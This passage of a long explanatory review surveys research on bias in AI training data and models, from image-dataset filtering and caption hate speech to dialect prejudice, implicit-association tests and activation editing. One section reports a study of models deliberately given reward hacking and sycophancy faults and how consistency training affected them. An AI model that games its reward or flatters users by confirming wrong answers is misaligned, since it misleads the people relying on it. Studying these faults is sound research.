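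These reductions seem too small to explain the change in the CEOs. If women had made up 20% of the CEOs before filtering, losing 14% of the women and 6% of the men would still leave them at 18.6%. The filters may have removed a larger share of women from business pictures than from the data as a whole, or sampling may have exaggerated the shift. OpenAI does not report how many men and women each model drew.

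### Reweighting what was left

OpenAI illustrates its correction with a dataset of pictures, half of cats and half of dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting every dog picture twice during training restores the balance.

To avoid choosing the features by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets. For each image $x$, this classifier estimated which dataset the image came from. The image's weight in training was then

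$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}.$$

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. In the pet example, dogs get a weight of 1.5 and cats 0.75, so each dog counts twice as much as each cat.

OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple, because a perfect one would learn the filter's exact rule and give every surviving image the same weight, which would change nothing. A simpler classifier detects that some broad kinds of image have become rarer and gives more weight to the remaining images of those kinds.

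With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" each differed from those in the unfiltered data by only 1%, in opposite directions. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights and found that it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples. OpenAI gives word counts only for the training data and no figures for the generated images.

This method needs no group labels, and developers do not have to choose a new reference distribution because the target is the original data. It therefore preserves the original surplus of male CEOs, a problem that OpenAI explicitly set aside. Developers could instead compute weights against a balanced collection, but someone would have to build it. Reweighting also cannot restore a kind of picture that the filter removed completely.

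For the next model, OpenAI made the filters less selective. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

### Hateful captions in LAION

LAION's datasets are public, so researchers can inspect them. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared the captions in LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, with those in the English part of LAION-5B, which has over 2 billion. The researchers ran a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. It flagged 0.298% of the captions from the smaller dataset and 0.344% of those from the larger one as hateful, targeted or aggressive.

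That is a relative increase of about 15%. The paper's more cautious figure of 12% comes from comparing the top of one confidence interval with the bottom of the other. LAION's makers also relaxed their standard for how well a caption had to match its image, so size may not be the cause. The detector also makes mistakes, such as giving a 90% probability of hate speech to a political headline about government spending and illegal immigrants.

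LAION provides a safety score for each image, but the score doesn't cover the caption. Of the images that the recommended cutoff classes as safe, about 0.24% had captions that the detector rated as probably hateful. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women, even though the pictures were inoffensive. Birhane and colleagues therefore recommend checking both text and images.

Even a perfect check for hateful content would do little about occupational stereotypes. A photograph of a man captioned "engineer at work" is not hateful, but it still adds to the skew toward male engineers. At the measured rate, the larger dataset contains about 8 million flagged captions, and deleting them would leave more than 99% of the data unchanged.

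### Racial misclassification as the data grew

A second audit, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), tested 14 versions of CLIP, each trained on one of these two datasets. Each model labeled photographs of 597 people with neutral expressions and identical gray T-shirts. It chose from eight labels, including "human being", "criminal", "suspicious person" and several animals. The table shows how often two of the models chose "criminal" for men.

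| Group | Smaller model, 400 million images | Smaller model, 2 billion | Larger model, 400 million images | Larger model, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89.0% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 77.4% |
| Latino men | 84.1% | 38.5% | 1.9% | 71.2% |
| White men | 62.6% | 26.9% | 8.1% | 61.3% |
| Asian men | 41.8% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 28.9% |

More data made the "criminal" label less common in the smaller model and far more common in the larger one. But much of the increase came from the larger model switching from "suspicious person" to "criminal". For Black men, its average probability of "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points while that of "suspicious person" fell by 65, and that of "human being" barely changed. For Asian men, the probability of "human being" rose by 50 points.

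Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or wording could reverse their audit's results. The audit is good evidence that a larger web scrape does not reliably dilute racist associations, but weak evidence that it generally strengthens them. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP models trained on more data reproduce subtler human biases about faces. Stable Diffusion models that use CLIP as their text encoder learn such biases too.

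### Balancing a billion images and captions

The most thorough test of rebalancing also used CLIP. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models, each on a billion image-caption pairs. They inferred gender and occupation from the images and captions, then adjusted the data so that men and women were equally common and gender was unrelated to occupation. This removed about 10% of the examples.

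Balancing the training data reduced both a general preference for one gender and the link between gender and occupation. The general preference depended mostly on the data the model saw last, so switching to balanced data for the final 10% of training largely corrected it. The link with occupation weakened in proportion to the time spent on balanced data, whether that came early or late in training. A short final phase of balanced training is therefore unlikely to remove occupational stereotypes.

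A model can also relearn a link through other features. Even if the data shows equal numbers of male and female pilots, cockpits look like other machinery, which may appear with men elsewhere in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had a language model suggest such features, including computers and briefcases, and balanced those too. This further reduced the general preference but made the correction for occupations less effective, probably because the data could not satisfy all the constraints at once. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) similarly found that balancing the labeled features in smaller image collections hardly changed bias amplification.

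Balancing the data tended to improve image classification but modestly worsen the matching of images with captions. With better data filtering and a newer model design, both improved slightly, with accuracy on ImageNet rising from 77% to 77.5%. Still, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balanced data is not enough to ensure fair behavior when people use the model. Their models match images with text rather than generate images, so the experiment does not show how far the same data would balance a generator's output.

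### What text filters remove

Language-model developers also filter their data, often with word lists. C4, a large collection of English web text, excludes every page that contains a word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled to clean up a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) compares C4 with a version that skips this step.

The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Among 100,000 of the removed pages, only 31% fell into largely sexual topics. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mention sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage.

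A program trained on tweets identified the dialects, so it may have mislabeled some web pages. The word list also explains only part of the imbalance. African American English makes up 0.07% of C4, and by a rough calculation it would make up 0.11% without the list.

Other filters use classifiers. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages from 2024 and counted how many sentences about identifiable people each one removed. They divided the people by gender and into Western and "post-colonial" groups. Four of the filters show the range of results:

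| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| A toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to WebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier in the table affected women most, as Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude about filtering in general, but the two quality filters removed far more text and affected men more. Women account for about 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. By a rough calculation, the word list lowers this share to 21.2% and the WebText filter raises it to 24.7%. These counts do not show whether the remaining text describes women in stereotyped ways.

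Outsiders can rarely check the data behind leading models for such effects. In a survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the reports on GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several others do not mention how the developers filtered harmful content.

Filtering is better suited to removing a topic than to removing an association or a shortcut. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used it to keep hazardous biological knowledge out of 6.9-billion-parameter language models. The researchers trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering, and their strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A filter can look for documents about dangerous biology, but the association between "engineer" and "he" is spread across countless ordinary sentences. The word-overlap shortcut is even harder to filter out, because no single document contains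 it.

### Swapping gendered words

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the text instead of deleting it. In its simplest form, a program copies the training data, replaces gendered words with their counterparts, and adds the altered copy to the original. If "engineer" occurred with "he" 80% of the time, it now occurs equally often with "he" and "she". The method therefore lets a model match its data and still be balanced, but word-for-word replacement soon goes wrong:

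| Original | After swapping | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The woman cleaned the kitchen. | The man cleaned the kitchen. | None |
| Her teacher was proud of her. | His teacher was proud of his. | "Her" can mean "his" or "him" |
| Elizabeth said she was the queen. | Elizabeth said he was the king. | The name no longer fits |
| She has hot flashes because of menopause. | He has hot flashes because of menopause. | The sentence is usually nonsense |

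*Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the menopause example and points out that augmentation also makes the dataset larger and training longer. Errors are fairly uncommon in English. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) found 22 incorrect sentences in a sample of 500, mostly with mismatched names and pronouns. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) notes that the task is much harder in inflected languages, where a program must also find and change the other words that refer to the same person.

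Leaving sentences with names untouched avoids some errors but can make the bias worse. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that a sentence about Tom, a powerful executive, would then appear twice with "he" and never with "she". They paired 2,500 male names with 2,500 female names of similar frequency and swapped the names too. They also altered a random half of the documents rather than adding an altered copy of every one.

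The researchers tested this on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. In embeddings trained on news text, the association of men with math and women with art disappeared, but the association of men with careers and women with family fell only from 1.74 to 1.45 on the same scale.

In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) replaced the swapping rules with a language model trained on 98,583 rewrites by 524 crowdworkers. This model can change gender, race or age while keeping the grammar consistent. They used it to rewrite RoBERTa's training data, then pretrained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. The table compares RoBERTa and FairBERTa at two data sizes. The bias rows give the percentage of tests that revealed a bias.

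| Measure | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias (HolisticBias) | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| Race bias (HolisticBias) | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Age bias (HolisticBias) | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Word and sentence associations (WEAT/SEAT) | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| Average score on six language tasks | 83.3 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 84.7 |

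Rewriting did not reduce performance, and most bias measures improved. But the improvement in gender bias on HolisticBias shrank from 16 points to 5 with the larger dataset, and age bias got worse. Training the model, which is tiny by current standards, took 500,000 steps on 256 graphics processors.

Rewriting also changes facts. The program turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about a King Victor, who never existed. Qian and colleagues accept this for research but say the method may not suit tasks that depend on facts. A general-purpose language model has to answer questions about history, so its developers would need to preserve true statements about real people while changing the patterns around them.

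Developers can rewrite the captions in an image generator's training data without altering the pictures. The 2025 Re-LAION-Caption 19M paper reports that training on structured captions makes image generators follow prompts more closely. That might help when a model fails to generate a woman when prompted for one, but it does not change how many women appear in the training pictures.

### Generated images in future training data

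People now post generated images on the web, where developers may collect them to train future models. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) simulated this by replacing 20% to 100% of the images in two datasets with images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the original captions. They then trained CLIP-type models and image-captioning models on the resulting datasets.

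Bias did not consistently increase as the share of generated images in the training data rose. In the CLIP experiments, one gender gap in image search narrowed, an age gap widened and a skin-tone gap stayed the same, while half of the results showed no clear trend. For one captioning model, a measure of how much the captions amplified skin-tone bias rose from 1.1 to 3.1. For another, it was 2.2 both with no generated images and with only generated ones.

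Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The original datasets were already skewed, with one containing about nine times as many images of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people, so biased replacements may have changed little. Stable Diffusion also blurred many faces, which could have accidentally kept models from learning gender or age. Better image generators would remove this effect.

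The experiment probably understates the risk for another reason. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion barely amplifies bias when prompted with training captions, but users often write shorter prompts. Pictures of engineers generated from neutral prompts show fewer women than the training images as a whole, so adding many such pictures to the web would lower the overall share of women even if the model only reproduced its training data.

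Whether the bias compounds over several generations depends on the share of generated images and on how much each model amplifies. Suppose human-made images have a skew of $s_0$ points, a share $g$ of each new training set is generated, and each model adds $a$ points to the skew of its data. The skew then settles at

$$s = s_0 + \frac{g}{1-g}\,a,$$

unless it reaches the maximum first. With $a$ at 4.35 points, the average amplification that caption matching left unexplained in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the skew would grow by 4.35 points if half the images were generated and by 39 points if 90% were. With $a$ at 0.68, the figure for training captions, it would grow by only 6 points even at 90%. Chen and colleagues tested a single round of training on at most 2.8 million images, so their results cannot show which of these cases is closer to what will happen on the web.

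## Does further training debias a language model?

Further training makes a language model much less likely to give a stereotyped answer when a prompt names a social group. It has less effect when the prompt only hints at the group, for example through dialect or religious customs, although the gap is smaller in some recent commercial models. Researchers have tried several remedies for the remaining bias, and the one with the strongest results edits the model's internal activity while it runs, without further training.

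### Judging people by their dialect

The best-known evidence that post-training can leave a prejudice in place concerns African American English. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) paired 2,019 tweets in this dialect with translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy" and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each text into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that 12 models assigned to adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy". They also used tweets that did not come in matched pairs, and none of the prompts mentioned race.

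The adjectives came from a series of surveys, starting in 1933, in which Americans chose the traits they considered typical of ethnic groups. The traits the models associated with the dialect were closest to the 1933 answers and even more negative on average. But when asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive traits.

The dialect also affected decisions. In a mock trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In a murder case, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures pool the matched and unmatched tweets, so some of the difference may come from the tweets' content.

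Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of post-training by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI further trained on human feedback. The table shows how favorable the models' top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| How the prompt conveys the group | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Quotes text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

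Chance could explain the second change but not the first. Hofmann and colleagues also write that human feedback is associated with stronger covert prejudice, but the increase they measured could easily be due to chance. With nine prompts per condition, the test could have missed a modest change in either direction, and the two models may differ in other ways besides their use of human feedback.

### Later tests of dialect

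Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave the same 2,019 pairs to Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, which rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three models rated the standard English versions higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. The ratings differed most on articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, where a model may be rating a tweet's spelling and grammar more than its author. The differences in determination were close to zero.

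Showing both versions in one prompt made the differences larger, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for uses like hiring, where a model may compare candidates directly.

Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming the dialect increases the bias. This is compatible with the seemingly contrary finding of Hofmann and colleagues, who asked about African Americans without quoting any text. Kondapally and colleagues instead added a label to a tweet that already showed the dialect. The label increased the bias mainly in side-by-side comparisons, and slightly reduced it when Llama and DeepSeek rated tweets one at a time.

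A model can also favor standard English when the task doesn't involve judging a speaker. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models all assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to one in African American English, even when the preceding text was in African American English. This is expected if pretraining data contains far more standard English. The models differed more when they had to choose between two continuations. After text in African American English, Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 chose African American English 63.4% of the time.

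### Word associations in models that pass bias tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, 2025) found a similar gap for other stereotypes. On a standard set of questions that don't give enough information for an answer, GPT-4 correctly answered that the information was insufficient 98% of the time, instead of guessing from a stereotype. They then gave eight models a task based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with traits. Each model received a shuffled list of words and had to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each word.

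An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), illustrates the scoring. For a list of wedding and office words, the score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{wedding words given to Julia}}{\text{all wedding words}} + \frac{\text{office words given to Ben}}{\text{all office words}} - 1.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and random answers average zero. In one example, GPT-4 gave "boy" to five of seven science words and "girl" to five of seven humanities words, for a score of 0.43. In another, it gave "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

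The task has no right answer and practically requires the model to make associations, so a high score does not show that a model would treat anyone unfairly. "Black" and "white" also have meanings unrelated to race, as in "a black mood". Bai and colleagues therefore added a decision test. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. Bias was weaker in these decisions than in the word lists, but it again appeared for 19 stereotypes.

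Larger models scored higher on the word test. This doesn't necessarily mean they are more prejudiced, because a weak model that answers almost at random will score close to zero. The same caution applies to *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of medical stereotypes in which GPT-4o scored 0.45 and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on newer models, using 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. Without reasoning, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B scored between 0.41 and 0.59. Reasoning only partly suppresses other shortcuts. In this test, it lowered Claude's score from 0.59 to 0.18 but barely changed Gemini's or Llama's. It did not reduce associations with no social content, such as the negative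 connotation of "cause". This suggests that reasoning helps some models apply what post-training taught them about stereotypes but leaves the underlying associations in place.

### Hints and labels in 2026 models

In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) compared questions that name people's social groups with questions that only hint at them. A story might describe an old man and a younger man talking in a park, then ask who has trouble remembering things. The story doesn't reveal this, so the correct answer is "unknown". The hinted version replaces the men with Person A, who has wrinkles, and Person B, who has smooth skin. The researchers kept only hints that human annotators linked to the intended group.

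The bias score in the table runs from −1 to 1, and "unknown" counts as zero.

| Model | Correct, group named | Correct, group hinted at | Bias, group named | Bias, group hinted at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86% | 21% | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 30% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98% | 40% | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
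| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, did not have this effect. When given such details, the open models correctly answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time.

Across the eight open models in the study, the average bias score rose from 0.05 when the story named the groups to 0.31 when it hinted at them. Most of this increase came from the models guessing more often, as their guess rate rose from about 13% to 73%. By a rough calculation from these averages, about 70% of the guesses followed the stereotype in both cases. Post-training seems to have taught these models when to withhold an answer without much changing what they guess.

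The three commercial models did better than the open ones. GPT-5-mini often guessed when it had only hints, but its guesses leaned slightly toward the stereotype. Further training can therefore probably reduce bias more than it has in the open models, although the companies may also have used different pretraining data. Vedula and colleagues tested the commercial models on only 600 questions, so small differences between them mean little.

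The models did worst on caste, the hereditary social hierarchy of South Asia. With hints, the open models had an average bias score of 0.60 for caste, while several scored near zero for gender. Researchers have studied gender bias far more than caste bias, so developers may have trained more against gender bias.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, also found that models often avoid stereotypes by declining to answer. The team, from the AI security company Enkrypt AI, tested seven models on seven kinds of task. When GPT-5.4-mini was asked to choose between people from different groups for a position or a resource, it refused 22.9% of the time, and every choice it did make followed the stereotype. On sentence completions, a less obvious test of bias, it refused only 1.6% of the time and followed the stereotype in 57.4% of its answers.

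Those figures show nearly the reverse of what Kumar and colleagues conclude, which is that models counter stereotypes when a test is obvious and reproduce them when it isn't. The answers to the more obvious test were the more stereotyped ones. Their evidence better supports the narrower finding that models refuse more often when a stereotype is insulting. Across the seven models, 8.7% of prompts that asked which caste fits an insulting description were refused, compared with 1.0% for flattering descriptions. Flattering answers can still reproduce the caste hierarchy, for example by associating Brahmins, a high caste, with purity.

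### Why associations survive post-training

The usual objective of preference training helps to explain these results. Many methods reward approved answers but also penalize the model for moving far from its starting point. If $\pi_0(y|x)$ is the probability that the model originally gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the ideal result of such training is

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

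where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The odds between two answers therefore change only if their rewards differ. Suppose a model prefers "he" to "she" by 4 to 1 in some context. If both earn the same reward, the odds remain 4 to 1. To make them even, "she" would need a reward that is higher by $\beta\ln 4$, or about $1.4\beta$.

Raters who compare answers about African Americans will tend to reject insulting ones, so those answers earn lower rewards. But Hofmann and colleagues point out that common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat African American English and Standard American English equally. The formula treats each prompt separately, while a real model also generalizes across prompts. In the open models that Vedula and colleagues tested, however, what the models learned from prompts that named a group carried over poorly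 to prompts that only hinted at it.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning

Researchers disagree about which stage of training affects bias more. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases like "We are". Nearly all the models with only pretraining favored their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with post-training did. Post-training can therefore change open-ended text as well as answers to direct questions.

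Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether debiasing a pretrained model still helps after someone fine-tunes it as a classifier. On two tasks, debiasing did little to reduce the classifier's discriminatory behavior. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the remaining disparities better than biases in the pretrained model did. But simple changes to how often groups and labels occurred together in the fine-tuning data were ineffective, so pretraining still played a part.

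*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separates the effects of pretraining and finetuning more directly, by swapping instruction datasets between pretrained models and checking whether each bias followed the dataset or the model. Biases mostly followed the pretrained model. However, the study tested cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists find in people, and social stereotypes may behave differently.

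Both sets of findings would be consistent if a bias depends mainly on the training stage whose data is most relevant to the behavior. A classifier's fine-tuning data gives the correct label for every example, so a skew in those labels directly affects the decision that researchers later measure. A general instruction dataset may contain very few examples that would reveal a particular error of judgment, so the pretrained tendency remains. If so, cleaning the data for only one stage is not enough. Fine-tuning can also add new shortcuts, as the experiments with planted tokens showed.

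### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to be biased. Vedula and colleagues tried this on the open models with stories that only hinted at the groups. An instruction to be fair lowered the average bias score from 0.31 to 0.13, and step-by-step reasoning had about the same effect. Adding five worked examples to the instruction lowered the average to 0.06, though the score for caste was still 0.23. The examples came from the same dataset, so they may mainly have taught the models that "unknown" is often the right answer in this test.

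Earlier studies had found that such instructions also remove bias in simple hiring tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this holds in more realistic conditions. They gave models real resumes, changed only the name to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

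When the prompt contained little else, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added details from the careers pages of companies such as Meta and General Motors, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, both in commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and in open ones. The models' stated reasons for their decisions were neutral and didn't mention race or gender.

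The bias favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men in every model and scenario where it appeared. This is the opposite of the stereotype in GPT-4's recommendations for executive and secretarial jobs. The models may have learned it from post-training that overcorrected for such stereotypes, but the experiment doesn't identify the source. It does show that models can have unwanted biases other than traditional stereotypes, and that a test for one kind of bias may miss the other.

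The added details may also have exposed a preference the model already had. When a model accepts nearly every candidate, its acceptance rates can't differ much between groups. Telling it to accept only the top 10% creates more close decisions, in which a slight preference can change the outcome. In either case, passing the simple test did not show that the instructions would work in practice.

### Fine-tuning on counterexamples

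Developers can also fine-tune a model on pairs of examples that differ only in the feature it should ignore. Kondapally and colleagues did this with their tweets by recording the scores that Llama-3.1-8B gave to each standard English version, then training the model to give the same scores to the version in African American English. The goal was equal treatment, but using the standard English scores as the target assumes that they are right.

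When the model rated tweets one at a time, the standardized difference between dialects fell for about half of the traits. In side-by-side comparisons, it fell for four traits and grew for eight. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its results section reports that the differences for both grew.

These mixed results may be partly due to how bias is measured. The measure divides the average difference between paired scores by the standard deviation of those differences, and successful training should shrink both. If the average difference falls from 0.5 points to 0.2 and the standard deviation falls from 1.0 to 0.3, the measure rises from 0.50 to 0.67 even though the model treats the dialects more equally. The average differences in points would be easier to interpret.

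### Replacing familiar names with symbols

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, try to keep a model from relying on familiar associations. They identify the events in a question and replace them with arbitrary symbols. A question about smoking and cancer becomes one about two unnamed events, so the model cannot answer from what it learned about smoking in pretraining. After fine-tuning on only 100 such examples, models with about 3 billion weights outperformed models given ordinary fine-tuning on two reasoning tests, including on questions unlike those in training.

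Clarke and colleagues found that a model can score high on CLadder, one of the tests, by using surface patterns alone. Renaming the events removes the help a model gets from a familiar story, but it does not necessarily remove those patterns. The method also suits only tasks whose logic survives the change of names, which rules out judging resumes, since an employer could not assess a resume whose contents had been replaced by symbols.

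### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training uses no human labels. It trains a model to give similar answers to different versions of a prompt, or to imitate answers it selected from its own attempts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, after deliberately giving each model a fault.

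One fault was a shortcut in restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the ambiance tended to have ratings of 3 or 4, and the researchers reversed this pattern in the test. Other faults included reward hacking and sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a math problem.

Five of the methods train the model on its own answers. They reduced reliance on the restaurant shortcut in half of the 173 runs and increased it in the other half, as one would expect if they had no effect. The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. One method trains the model to give the same answer to both prompts, and the other trains it to have the same internal activity for both. The table shows the average change in how often each fault appeared, in percentage points.

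| Fault | Matching answers | Matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Shortcut in restaurant reviews | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Each method had 20 runs per fault. For the shortcut, matching answers helped in 14 of its 20 runs, and matching internal activity helped in 6 of its 20. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time, so neither result is good evidence of an effect.

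Self-agreement might not remove a shortcut because, if a model always associates ambiance with a good rating, its answers already agree with each other, and training on them only repeats the association. Africa and Mani offer a similar explanation for sycophancy, which was also a stable behavior in these models. Reward hacking took more varied forms and was easier to disrupt. But agreement may not have caused the drop in reward hacking, because training on a single unselected answer to each prompt also reduced it.

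### Separating the shortcut from the task

Another approach works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer as it processes text. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained two simple classifiers on these numbers. One predicts the correct label and the other predicts whether the shortcut is present. Each has a list of weights, $w_{task}$ or $w_{shortcut}$, that can be treated as a direction. Their overlap is

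$$\left|\frac{w_{task}\cdot w_{shortcut}}{\|w_{task}\|\,\|w_{shortcut}\|}\right|,$$

which is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. Singh then added a penalty to fine-tuning that discourages this overlap.

The experiments used Llama and Gemma models with about a billion weights and shortcuts that held in 99% of the training examples. In one dataset, negative movie reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lowercase. The second used word overlap between sentences, the shortcut that McCoy and colleagues had found in BERT. The penalty improved accuracy on data without the shortcut in all four cases:

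| Shortcut and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters, Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capital letters, Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Word overlap, Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap, Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |

All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, which would be an unlikely coincidence across two models and two tasks. Singh ran each experiment with one random seed, so the results need replication before anyone relies on them.

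A third shortcut, the label "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" before each review, also casts doubt on the measure. The penalty did not help there, which Singh explains by saying that the two directions already hardly overlapped. But Llama still did 30 points worse without the speaker labels than with them, twice the loss from word overlap, so a model can evidently depend heavily on a shortcut even when this measure is close to zero.

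### Editing activations

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing activations directly, with no further training. For race, they ran a model on short artificial texts about people of different races and averaged its activations for each of two groups. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction $u$ of length 1. They then found the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along this direction. Whenever the model reads a resume, the edit replaces each activation $v$ with

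$$v' = v + (b - u\cdot v)\,u.$$

If one group averages 2 along the direction $u$ and the other averages 6, the edit sets every candidate's value to 4 and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender and applied the edit at every layer. The simpler option of setting the value to zero left some models unable to give a valid answer.

The edit usually brought the difference in interview rates below 1 percentage point, and always below 2.5, even with the realistic details that had made the written warnings ineffective. Average acceptance rates in the unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and a Mistral model, and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3 models.

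The edit also worked on resumes that had no names but mentioned a college. It reduced the difference in how the models treated members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, and those from Georgetown and Emory. Because the edit used a direction learned from unrelated texts about race, this suggests that the models were inferring race from the colleges, and not only prestige or region.

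An instruction leaves the information about race in place and relies on the model to ignore it in each new situation. The edit removes much of that information before it can affect the decision, so it depends less on the wording of the prompt. But the edit requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that uses GPT-4o through OpenAI's service cannot apply it, although OpenAI could. Someone also has to name the attribute in advance and collect examples of it, as with group labels for a classifier.

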